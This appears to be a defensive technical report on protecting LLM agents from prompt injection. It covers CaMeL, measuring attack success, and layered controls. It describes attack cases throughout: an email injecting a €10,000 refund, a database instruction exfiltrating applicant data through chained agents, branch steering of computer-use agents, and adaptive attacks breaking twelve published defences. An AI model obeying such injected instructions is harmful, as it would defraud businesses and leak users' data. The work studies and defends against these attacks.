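In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a design meant to keep an agent useful while preventing untrusted text from determining its actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. One plans the work and never receives untrusted text, while the other processes that text but has no tools.

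Suppose an employee opens order 4471 and asks the assistant to read the customer's latest email and refund the order if the customer reports damage. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but not the email.
2. It writes a short program containing every action the assistant may take:

```
email   = read_latest_email(order=4471)
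damaged = ask_reader("Does this email report damage? yes/no", email)
if damaged == "yes":
    payment = get_payment_record(order=4471)
    request_refund(payee=payment.card, amount=payment.price)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It stores the email in a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. When the program needs to understand the email, the interpreter sends it to the reading model, which can return only an answer of the requested type.
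5. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
6. Before each tool runs, a security policy checks the labels on the values it is about to receive. Here, the policy could require the payee and amount to come from the payment records.

If the email contains an instruction to send €10,000 to a bank account, that instruction may fool the reading model, but the model can only output yes or no. The worst result is a refund of order 4471, for the price paid, to the card the customer used.

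The labels matter when the plan is less careful. If the planning model had written a program that took the refund amount from the reading model, the email could have set the amount without adding a step. The policy would block that refund because the amount's label shows that it came from the email. In tests with one model reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 injections of one type succeeded when CaMeL's policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

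The retailer's assistant normally handles emails without an employee writing a request for each one. For routine refunds, the retailer could write the request once and reuse it, filling in the order number from its own system. But the planning model can't read the email, so this doesn't work when the necessary steps depend on what the email says, as when a customer wants to combine two orders, change the address on one and return part of the other.

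If untrusted text supplies the plan, injected instructions can again control what the agent does. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested this task without policies, the planning model wrote a loop that could run any tool the file named, which gave the attacker full control.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's task-completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. CaMeL may not have caused all of the failures, because undefended models completed between 23% and 89% of AgentDojo's tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests when no attack was present.

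*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much lower completion rate for its adapted version of CaMeL. The agent finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, though none of 629 attacks succeeded. With the paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, the agent finished 59 tasks, and most attacks were still blocked. This defence lets the agent choose each action after seeing earlier results, which makes tasks easier to complete but gives up CaMeL's fixed plan.

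Part of the difference between 67% and 30% may come from how each team set up the benchmark. CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it receives any, so it needs a description of the output format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it. A company that wants to use CaMeL should therefore document its tools' output formats first.

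CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails with the second model could take more than ten seconds, which is acceptable for email but slow for a live chat. Somebody also has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, and a company with hundreds of tools may end up with policies that contradict one another.

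### Gaps around CaMeL's guarantee

CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the request, the planning model processes any injection in it as part of a trusted instruction. The retailer should let employees select an email by its number so they don't need to paste it.

Information can also leak without passing through a labelled value. Tallam and Miller describe a program that contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number. Each visit is harmless, but anyone who can see the site's log can count the visits and learn the number. Limiting such loops or combining the visits into one request closes this leak.

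Connecting several protected agents can also undo the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent kept the database text from its own planning model but included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its planning model added the email to the outsider to its plan.

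The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text derived from a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were a fixed set, and all of them failed against one of the five models even without CaMeL. The case for multi-CaMeL therefore rests more on its design than on the difference between 0.2% and 0.0%.

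### Agents that use a screen

Computer-use agents look at screenshots, then click and type. They normally decide on each click after seeing the result of the last one, which makes a fixed plan difficult. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to such agents in January by having the planning model write out alternatives in advance.

Before each action, the program has a separate model describe the screen, checks the description against an expected condition and chooses a branch. For example, if a cookie notice is visible, the program closes it; otherwise it continues. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About half the steps in a typical plan never ran, because they were for situations that didn't arise.

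The method used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. An alternative that planned one step at a time, with the screen's contents hidden from the planning model, used 29.6 times as many, because it had to reread the whole history at every step.

Foerster and colleagues report that the method kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The protected agent completed 62 of 109 tasks, with a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. The 109 tasks were apparently those that an undefended agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. On the first attempt, the protected agent completed 31 of the 109, or 28%. A user doing real work would need a way to tell which of the five plans was right, and repeating some tasks, such as a purchase, could do harm.

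An attacker can't add a new action to the plan but may be able to influence which branch the program takes or where it clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement looked like a cookie notice. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. In another attack, the researchers changed the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen returned the advertisement's position instead of the position of the item specified in the plan.

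The researchers tried two defences. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code caught a simple fake notice, but not one inside a more flexible type of advertisement that could also change that code. Asking a second model to check the first raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent. The second model still missed the altered pixels, even when the researchers made it so cautious that it raised many false alarms.

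CaMeL's policies are little help here, because a click at the same position on the screen might close a notice or approve a payment. A policy can check the payee and amount in a call to a refund tool, so the retailer should connect its assistant to the payment service's API instead of having it click through the service's website.

### The two strategies in the refund example

Return to the refund tool that accepts any payee and any amount up to €10,000. Suppose that each injected email has an independent 2% chance of making the model obey, and that the attacker always asks for the maximum. The average loss per email is

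0.02 × €10,000 = €200.

The table compares this with three possible improvements, for an attacker who sends 100 emails.

| Design | Chance that at least one email works | Largest single payment to the attacker | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of obedience, €10,000 limit | 87% | €10,000 | €20,000 |
| 0.2% chance of obedience, €10,000 limit | 18% | €10,000 | €2,000 |
| 2% chance of obedience, €100 limit | 87% | €100 | €200 |
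| Email text can't set the payee or amount | 0% | €0 | €0 |

Making the model ten times more resistant reduces the average loss to a tenth, but the attacker can bring it back to €20,000 by sending 1,000 emails. The lower limit reduces the average loss more, although it doesn't make the attack less likely to succeed.

In the last design, the model only reports whether the customer is asking for a refund and why. Ordinary code then sets the payee and amount from the card and price in the original payment record. These would be the same even if the model obeyed every injection, so the retailer doesn't need to know whether it actually obeys 2% or 20% of them.

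The zero depends on closing some less obvious routes. If the model takes the order number from the email, whoever wrote the email can still set the payee and amount indirectly by choosing which order to refund. The code should therefore offer only orders that belong to the signed-in customer, and it shouldn't identify the customer by the email's sender address, which an attacker can forge. The assistant also mustn't be able to edit payment records, or an attacker could use an injected email to replace the card first and then ask for the refund.

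A customer with a genuine order can still falsely claim that a blender is broken and get its price refunded. That is ordinary refund fraud, which the retailer also faced when people answered the emails.

The retailer can't treat the wording of replies this way, because a useful reply must depend on what the customer wrote, so it still needs a model that resists injection. It can limit the harm by removing any link that isn't on its own list, sending the reply only to the signed-in customer's registered address, and giving the assistant access only to that customer's orders.

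## Testing how far a control lowers attack success

The retailer can read its own code to confirm that refunds go only to the original card. But how often an email filter keeps the assistant from obeying a hidden instruction depends on how a model behaves and what attackers write, so the retailer has to measure it by attacking the assistant with and without the filter.

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the filter makes it harder to get the assistant to promise a refund the retailer doesn't owe.

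### Setting up the test

Before anyone starts attacking, the retailer should write down who the attacker is and what counts as success.

| Decision | The retailer's choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | A reply that promises a refund the retailer doesn't owe |
| Knowledge | The attacker knows which base model and which filter the retailer uses |
| Access | The attacker can send emails and read the replies, and can practise on a downloaded copy of the model |
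| Budget | 100 emails per campaign |
| Success | Two staff members, who don't know whether the filter was on, agree that the reply makes such a promise |
| Harm to legitimate use | The share of 2,000 ordinary emails that get a worse answer because of the filter |

Defining success in advance keeps testers from settling borderline cases in the filter's favour. For example, the staff should decide before they see any results whether a reply saying that the assistant has "asked the returns team to refund you" counts as a promise.

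The testers then run the same attacks with the filter on and off, without changing the model, its settings or its instructions. Suppose 80 of 400 attacks succeed without the filter and 12 succeed with it. The success rate falls from 20% to 3%, a reduction of 85%.

The run without the filter also shows that the attacks can work. If only two of the 400 attacks had succeeded in that run, zero successes with the filter would be very weak evidence that the filter works. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends testing every attack procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, and notes that developers rarely report the result.

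These 400 attacks are a fixed set, and the people who wrote them had never seen the filter. A real attacker whose first email fails can write a different one, so the testers also need time to study the filter and design attacks against it. For a fair comparison, they should spend the same effort attacking the assistant without the filter.

An attack developed on a few test emails may work only on those emails. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how CAISI, NIST's centre for AI testing, avoided this problem when it tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The testers developed new injections on some of the agent's office tasks and measured them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three settings that the testers had not used to develop them,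 including banking and travel.

The test must also measure harm to legitimate use, because a filter that deletes every email would stop every attack. The 2,000 ordinary emails should include difficult ones, such as those from angry customers demanding an immediate refund.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the improved filter stops all 300 attacks in a new test. As before, n independent attacks that each have a chance p of succeeding all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

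(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

A filter that let through 1% of attacks would still pass this test about one time in 20. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials without a success | Success rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A limit of 1% per attempt still allows a campaign of 100 attempts to succeed 63% of the time, as calculated earlier. To show that such a campaign succeeds less than 5% of the time, the retailer would need about 5,840 attempts in a row to fail.

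Results above zero need an interval too. For the earlier test, the 95% interval is about 16% to 24% without the filter and 1.6% to 5.2% with it. Even if the true rates were 16% and 5.2%, the filter would have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

These calculations assume independent trials, but testers often write a few templates and vary the wording. If one version fails, similar versions probably will too. A common correction divides the number of trials by

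1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attacks per template and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 12 templates, 25 versions of each and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 attacks give about as much information as 88 independent ones. The limit then rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the similarity directly.

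Adaptive tests have far fewer independent trials than they seem to. An expert who sends 100 emails, each based on the reply to the last, has completed one trial of a campaign. If ten experts each run a campaign and all fail, the true chance that a campaign succeeds could still be as high as 26%.

How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is safe depends on how much more often the attacks fail against safe systems than against unsafe ones. In an invented example from Kaur, a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. It fails nine times as often against safe systems, so a single failure is considerable evidence of safety. If it instead broke 85% of safe systems, it would fail only 1.5 times as often against them as against unsafe ones.

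A report should also state what it counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of about 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that the card omits how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader can't work out the chance that a single response is harmful.

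### Repeating one attack and trying others

Two filters can have the same attack success rate for a single attempt but give very different protection against a campaign. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed against each filter. Every attempt against the first has a 1% chance of succeeding, while against the second, 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do.

| Filter | One randomly chosen attack, sent 100 times | 100 different attacks, each sent once |
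|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 1% chance | 63% | 63% |
| 1% of attacks always work | 1% | 63% |

An attacker gains nothing by resending a failed email against the second filter, but may succeed with a new one. The retailer can tell the two cases apart only if it sends each attack several times and records each attack's results separately. It may be able to block attacks individually if a few work every time, but not if every attack works occasionally.

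Real systems usually fall between these extremes. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the attackers would almost certainly have succeeded at all five tasks within 25 attempts. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because stealing files does far more damage than sending a harmless email.

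If target i has a success chance of pᵢ per attempt, the expected share of targets broken after N attempts is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance that a single attempt succeeds varies across harmful requests, and uses the result to predict the success of larger campaigns. It describes the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. In one distribution used for a simulation, the average chance is about 9%, but many requests have a chance close to zero. The formula predicts that 74% of requests from this distribution would succeed at least once within 100 attempts each, and 89% within 1,000. If every request had a 9% chance, the figure would already be above 99.9% after 100 attempts.

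One method used 100 attempts per request to predict an attack's success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points. A simpler method had an average error of about 12 points. The prediction applies only to the combination of attack, model and judge tested, not to new kinds of attack.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A retailer that tested only single attempts might choose a filter that stops the attack that is less dangerous over repeated attempts.

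### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each one, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to the defence. They used automated methods that improved an attack over many rounds and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

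The attack success rates originally reported for most of the twelve defenses were near zero. In tests with fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
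|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Over 90% |
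| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden second run of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MELON's two figures show how little protection secrecy gave. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing against small, fixed sets of attacks is misleading, and that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They consider automated attacks useful but not sufficient. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. The researchers also checked successful attacks by hand, because a model that judges success can be fooled. In their view, evaluators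 can't prove that a defence is robust and can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail.

The study deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and didn't measure how much harder each defence made an attack. An attack success rate above 95% against Spotlighting therefore doesn't mean that 95% of a fraudster's emails would work. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Filters could be worth the price for the retailer, whose attackers may mostly be customers copying a trick from the internet.

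The researchers mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the attacks and tasks varied. They warn against comparing the rates, so the results also do not show that PIGuard is the best of the twelve.

All twelve defences rely on a model to resist or recognise an attack. The study did not test designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what happens after the model has been fooled.

### ConfGuard's results, read line by line

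*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports fixed and adaptive tests side by side. The paper studies an AI agent that orders machine maintenance, using data from simulated jet engines. A separate model estimates each engine's remaining life from sensor readings.

ConfGuard adds two checks. The sensor check compares each estimate of an engine's remaining life with the engine's recent history, because remaining life can't rise or suddenly drop. The decision check compares the urgency the agent chose with the urgency that a fixed rule derives from the same estimate. If a check fails, a person may have to decide.

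In one set of tests, the attacker altered sensor readings to make healthy engines appear to need immediate maintenance. The table shows how often this worked, as a share of "healthy windows" (30-cycle stretches of data from engines in good condition). The adaptive attacker knew each defence's threshold and tried to stay below it.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | Not tested |
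| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Width-based method (rejects estimates that are too uncertain) | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Outlier detector | 0% | 50.4% |
| ConfGuard's sensor check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training and the outlier detector both fail about half the time against the adaptive attacker. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results would conclude that adversarial training stops about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that the outlier detector stops all of them. The last column doesn't show how much either control reduces the success of adaptive attacks, because there is no adaptive result for the undefended system.

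The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 1,000 windows for every defence except their own. If those windows were independent, the confidence interval around 48.5% would be about 45% to 52%. But they came from only 100 engines, and consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so the true uncertainty is larger, though still far too small to explain the rise from 3.7%.

ConfGuard's 4.6% figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an engine with an untampered history. An idealised attacker who kept trying while always staying within the check's limits succeeded on 63.8% of healthy windows. The higher figure is the relevant one for defenders who expect a persistent attacker.

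Arunkumar and colleagues also switched off one check at a time to see which attacks each one stops. These tests used a language model as the agent and 300 queries for each result. The text attack hid instructions in a maintenance document to change the urgency the agent chose.

| Checks in use | Text attack | Sensor attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, only a prompt with the decision rule | 29% | 54% |
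| Sensor check only | 26% | 8% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% |
| Both | 0% | 12% |

Each attack succeeded again when the check against it was missing. Using only the decision check also made the sensor attack more successful than using no check. Without the decision check, the agent sometimes responded to a false estimate by ordering a harmless inspection. The decision check rejected that choice and made the agent follow the false estimate. Testing the decision check only against text attacks would have missed this increase in the sensor attack's success.

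Arunkumar and colleagues count a text attack as successful if it changes the urgency from what the fixed rule requires. The check rejects every such change, so an attack can succeed only if the software has a bug. The 0% success rate for text attacks therefore means that the 300 queries exposed no bugs, and it is not a measured rate in the usual sense.

That zero applies only to injected instructions about the urgency of the work. Instructions that tried to change the part number, the technician or the schedule succeeded 16% of the time with both checks, compared with 18% with neither. The zero also depends on the sensor readings being genuine.

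An attacker may be able to make the agent almost useless without changing any of its decisions. The researchers altered the sensor readings to trigger the sensor check, which sent 96.1% of queries to human staff. In the tests with the language model, both checks together sent 8% of decisions to staff even when there was no attack.

### Measurements, guarantees and designs

A measured reduction, such as the fall from 20% to 3% in the retailer's test, depends on the attackers who took part. It is misleading if real attackers are more skilled, more patient or better informed. The result also goes out of date, so the retailer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the filter, or someone publishes a new attack.

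A mathematical guarantee covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. In the earlier example of partition aggregation, no choice of 219 inserted emails could change the answer. But people can easily think a guarantee covers something it doesn't.

ConfGuard's 5% guarantee, for instance, concerns false alarms. When there is no attack, the sensor check should send no more than 5% of an engine's windows to staff, averaged over engines. Individual engines can have higher rates, and in one test a tenth of them had rates of about 7.6% or more. The guarantee also requires the engines in use to resemble those used to set the threshold. In a simulation that broke this condition, the average rate reached 6.1% in one of ten runs.

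A design that removes a step from the attack path, as the retailer's refund design does, blocks the attack no matter how often the model obeys the attacker. People can still be misled if they forget the design's limits, as they might with ConfGuard's result of zero, or if the software doesn't match the design. Testers should therefore spend little time repeating the blocked attack. They will learn more by looking for bugs and for other routes to the same goal, such as a staff login that bypasses the refund rule.

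The retailer can use all three kinds of evidence for the same assistant. It can rely on the design for refunds and on measurement for the wording of replies, as long as it doesn't combine them into one "attack success rate".

### Why rates from different studies rarely compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and both estimates are accurate. If one company advertises a filter that lets through 1% of attacks and another advertises one that lets through 5%, the retailer can't conclude from these figures alone that the first filter is better.

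Studies often differ in how many attempts they allow. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods on the same model. The first method got 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. The first method's developers counted a request as broken if the most promising response succeeded. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

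The requests may not be equally harmful either. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may be behaving properly, but the study that used the set counts each answer as a successful attack.

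The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the comparison. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a).

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against each of two filters, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of those successes. If it also mislabels as successes 1% of failed attacks against the first filter and 3% against the second, the measured success rates will be about 1.9% and 3.9%. The second filter will look about twice as bad even though both are equally effective. When real successes are rare, most recorded successes may be failed attacks that the judge mislabelled.

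Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. They recommend checking a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system and each kind of attack.

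The retailer can avoid most of these problems by testing both filters itself, with the same emails, budget and judges, and giving attackers the same time to adapt to each. If it has to rely on the companies' own tests, it should ask for a record of every attempt, including the response and the judge's decision. It can use those records to recalculate the rates with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success, which it can't do from a single percentage.

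## Estimating the risk that remains with several controls in place

A test shows how a control performed against the attacks testers chose, on a system they had set up correctly. The retailer also needs to know what share of attacks will get past the control over a year of ordinary use.

A control's measured miss rate can vary widely between test collections even if no attacker adapts. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested controls that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One control, a set of 174 text patterns, missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that its developers had written and used to improve it. It missed 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud accounts and other systems the patterns weren't written for. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) reports a similar gap for a simulated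 set of chatbot defences, which detected 70.0% of the attacks Patil had written but only 47.0% of those in a public benchmark.

### Capability, coverage and reliability

The FAIR Institute uses three attributes that help explain the gap: capability (how well a control works by design), coverage (how much of the organisation it applies to) and reliability (how likely it is to be working as designed when needed).

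For controls that either work fully or not at all, FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* multiplies capability by reliability. Adding coverage as a third factor gives a rough estimate of performance in the field. Suppose the retailer improves its email filter until it stops 95% of attacks in tests. The filter checks 90% of incoming messages, because the chat window runs without it, and it works properly 98% of the time:

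0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84.

About 16% of attacks get past the filter, more than the 5% expected from the test. Extending the existing filter to the chat window would reduce the figure to about 7%, while a perfect filter with the same gaps in coverage would still let through about 12%.

This estimate assumes that attackers spread their attempts evenly across all channels, although many will prefer the unfiltered one. The FAIR Institute similarly warns against assuming that an organisation is 50% susceptible because half its systems have a control. If five of ten systems lack the control and an attacker tries three at random, the attacker has about a 92% chance of finding at least one unprotected system.

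Reliability depends on how often a control breaks and how long it stays broken. If it breaks F times a year and each failure lasts D days, the FAIR Institute estimates

reliability = (1 − F/365)ᴰ.

A control that fails once a year and stays down for 36 days is about 91% reliable. Repairing it after seven days instead raises its reliability to 98%.

### How controls decay

Controls mostly break when somebody changes something. The FAIR Institute lists new software releases, new network connections and staff changing jobs among the causes. Usually the person making the change didn't know what the control required, couldn't comply or chose not to. A control can also lose its effect because attackers have found a new method, even if the defender has changed nothing.

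Controls that depend on a language model can change without the operator noticing. Yang used several models to judge whether an action was dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Claude Opus 5. For 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered.

A deliberate model upgrade can also change how well a control works. In one collection of verdicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised four false alarms. An operator who replaced one model with the other but relied on the old test results would badly misjudge both the protection and the inconvenience to users.

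The retailer doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The assistant obeys more injections, or the filter's threshold no longer fits | Attack tests and ordinary emails, with and without the filter |
| New tool | The tool offers a way around the refund rule | Every attack path that could end at the new tool |
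| New permission | The assistant can edit the payment records that the rule relies on | What the assistant's login can actually read and change |
| Temporary exception | Nobody ends it | Who owns the exception and when it expires |

These checks require more than reading the configuration. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that test environments they had meant to isolate had been left connected to the internet. Trying to reach an outside address from inside such an environment tests its isolation more directly.

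### Multiplying the steps of one path

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack in which criminals use AI. The same structure works for attacks on an AI system:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Avoidance and deterrence reduce the number of attempts, resistance reduces the chance of success, and detection with a quick response reduces the loss.

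In Murray and colleagues' model, an attack succeeds only if every step does. Its chance of success is therefore the product of each step's probability of success given that the previous steps succeeded, like the earlier product for contact, action and success. These conditions matter because each step changes which attacks are left. Suppose the retailer's filter lets through 16% of injected emails, and the assistant would obey 2% of all injected emails if there were no filter. The emails that get through are probably subtler than the rest, so suppose the assistant obeys 8% of those. Then 1.28% of injected emails succeed, four times the 0.32% obtained by multiplying 16% by 2%.

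Multiplying success rates measured separately for each layer can also make a system look worse than it is. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an example of a care robot with three safety layers that all have to work. Taken separately, they work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, which gives a product of 78.7%. But the second and third layers work 94% and 96% of the time on cases that have passed the earlier layers, so the correct probability that all three work is 85.7%.

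An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. Suppose two methods each have an independent 20% chance of working. An attacker who can try both has a 36% chance of success (1 − 0.8²), while one who must pick a single method has a 20% chance. Murray and colleagues use separate rules for these two cases. They also treat each step as a complete success or a complete failure, which keeps the model manageable but leaves out partial successes, such as stealing half a database.

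### What a second or third layer adds

When several controls guard the same step, an attack gets through only if all of them miss it. In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) derives limits on how often this happens under different assumptions. For three controls that each miss 10% of attacks, the limits vary widely with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.1% |
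| A common cause defeats all three 2% of the time | about 2.1% |
| None | at most 10% |

If the layers are independent, their miss rates multiply, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Without that assumption, the retailer knows only that the joint rate can't exceed the lowest individual rate, because an attack that passes all three layers must pass each one. The joint rate reaches 10% if the same attacks defeat every layer.

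The middle row describes a common-cause failure, in which one event or weakness defeats several controls at once. Let γ be the chance of such an event, and suppose that the layers are otherwise independent with miss rates m₁, m₂ and m₃. At worst, every attack gets through while the common cause is present, so the joint miss rate is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × m₁m₂m₃ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%.

Nearly all of this joint miss rate comes from γ, the common-cause term. Doubling the number of layers to six would still leave 2.0%, while halving γ would leave 1.1%. To demonstrate a joint miss rate below 1%, a retailer therefore has to reduce the common cause rather than add more layers of the same kind.

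Correlation describes a looser connection, in which layers tend to miss the same attacks but don't always do so. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and correlation ρ, Eslamimehr gives

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both controls miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of attacks. Adding the second control cuts the misses roughly in half, whereas it would cut them to a tenth if the two controls' misses were independent.

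Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the same problem for methods of making AI systems behave safely. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail in one of every 10 billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable method can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. Suppose the retailer wants to back up a filter that misses 10% of attacks. A second filter that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, would leave a joint miss rate of 3.8%. An independent check that misses 20% would leave 2%.

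### Which layers fail together

Yang measured how often two controls missed the same dangerous actions, for a pair of language model judges and for a judge paired with text patterns. The two judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. The text patterns missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

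In Yang's test, a rule and a model made a better pair than two models, even though the rule was less accurate alone. The test was too small to establish that the rule and the model are independent. An attacker who knows the rule's patterns can also write an action that matches none of them, and nobody in the study tried this.

Improving one layer may not improve the combined protection. Adding patterns for cloud systems to Yang's rule layer reduced its misses by a fifth, but a set of three judges already caught every additional action it blocked. The retailer should therefore measure how many attacks a new control catches that its existing controls miss.

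The number of safeguards in place can be a very misleading measure of protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks of a small open model. Under the main attack, a classifier cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, one other safeguard lowered it only to 65%, and the remaining five made no clear difference. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against the classifier 19% of the time.

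They also tried to predict how the full set would perform from measurements of each safeguard alone. The prediction underestimated how many attacks got through in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. It also predicted that 60% of harmless test requests would be refused, but the measured rate was 83%. When safeguards run in sequence, earlier ones can change what later ones receive, so they need to be tested together, as combined training defences do.

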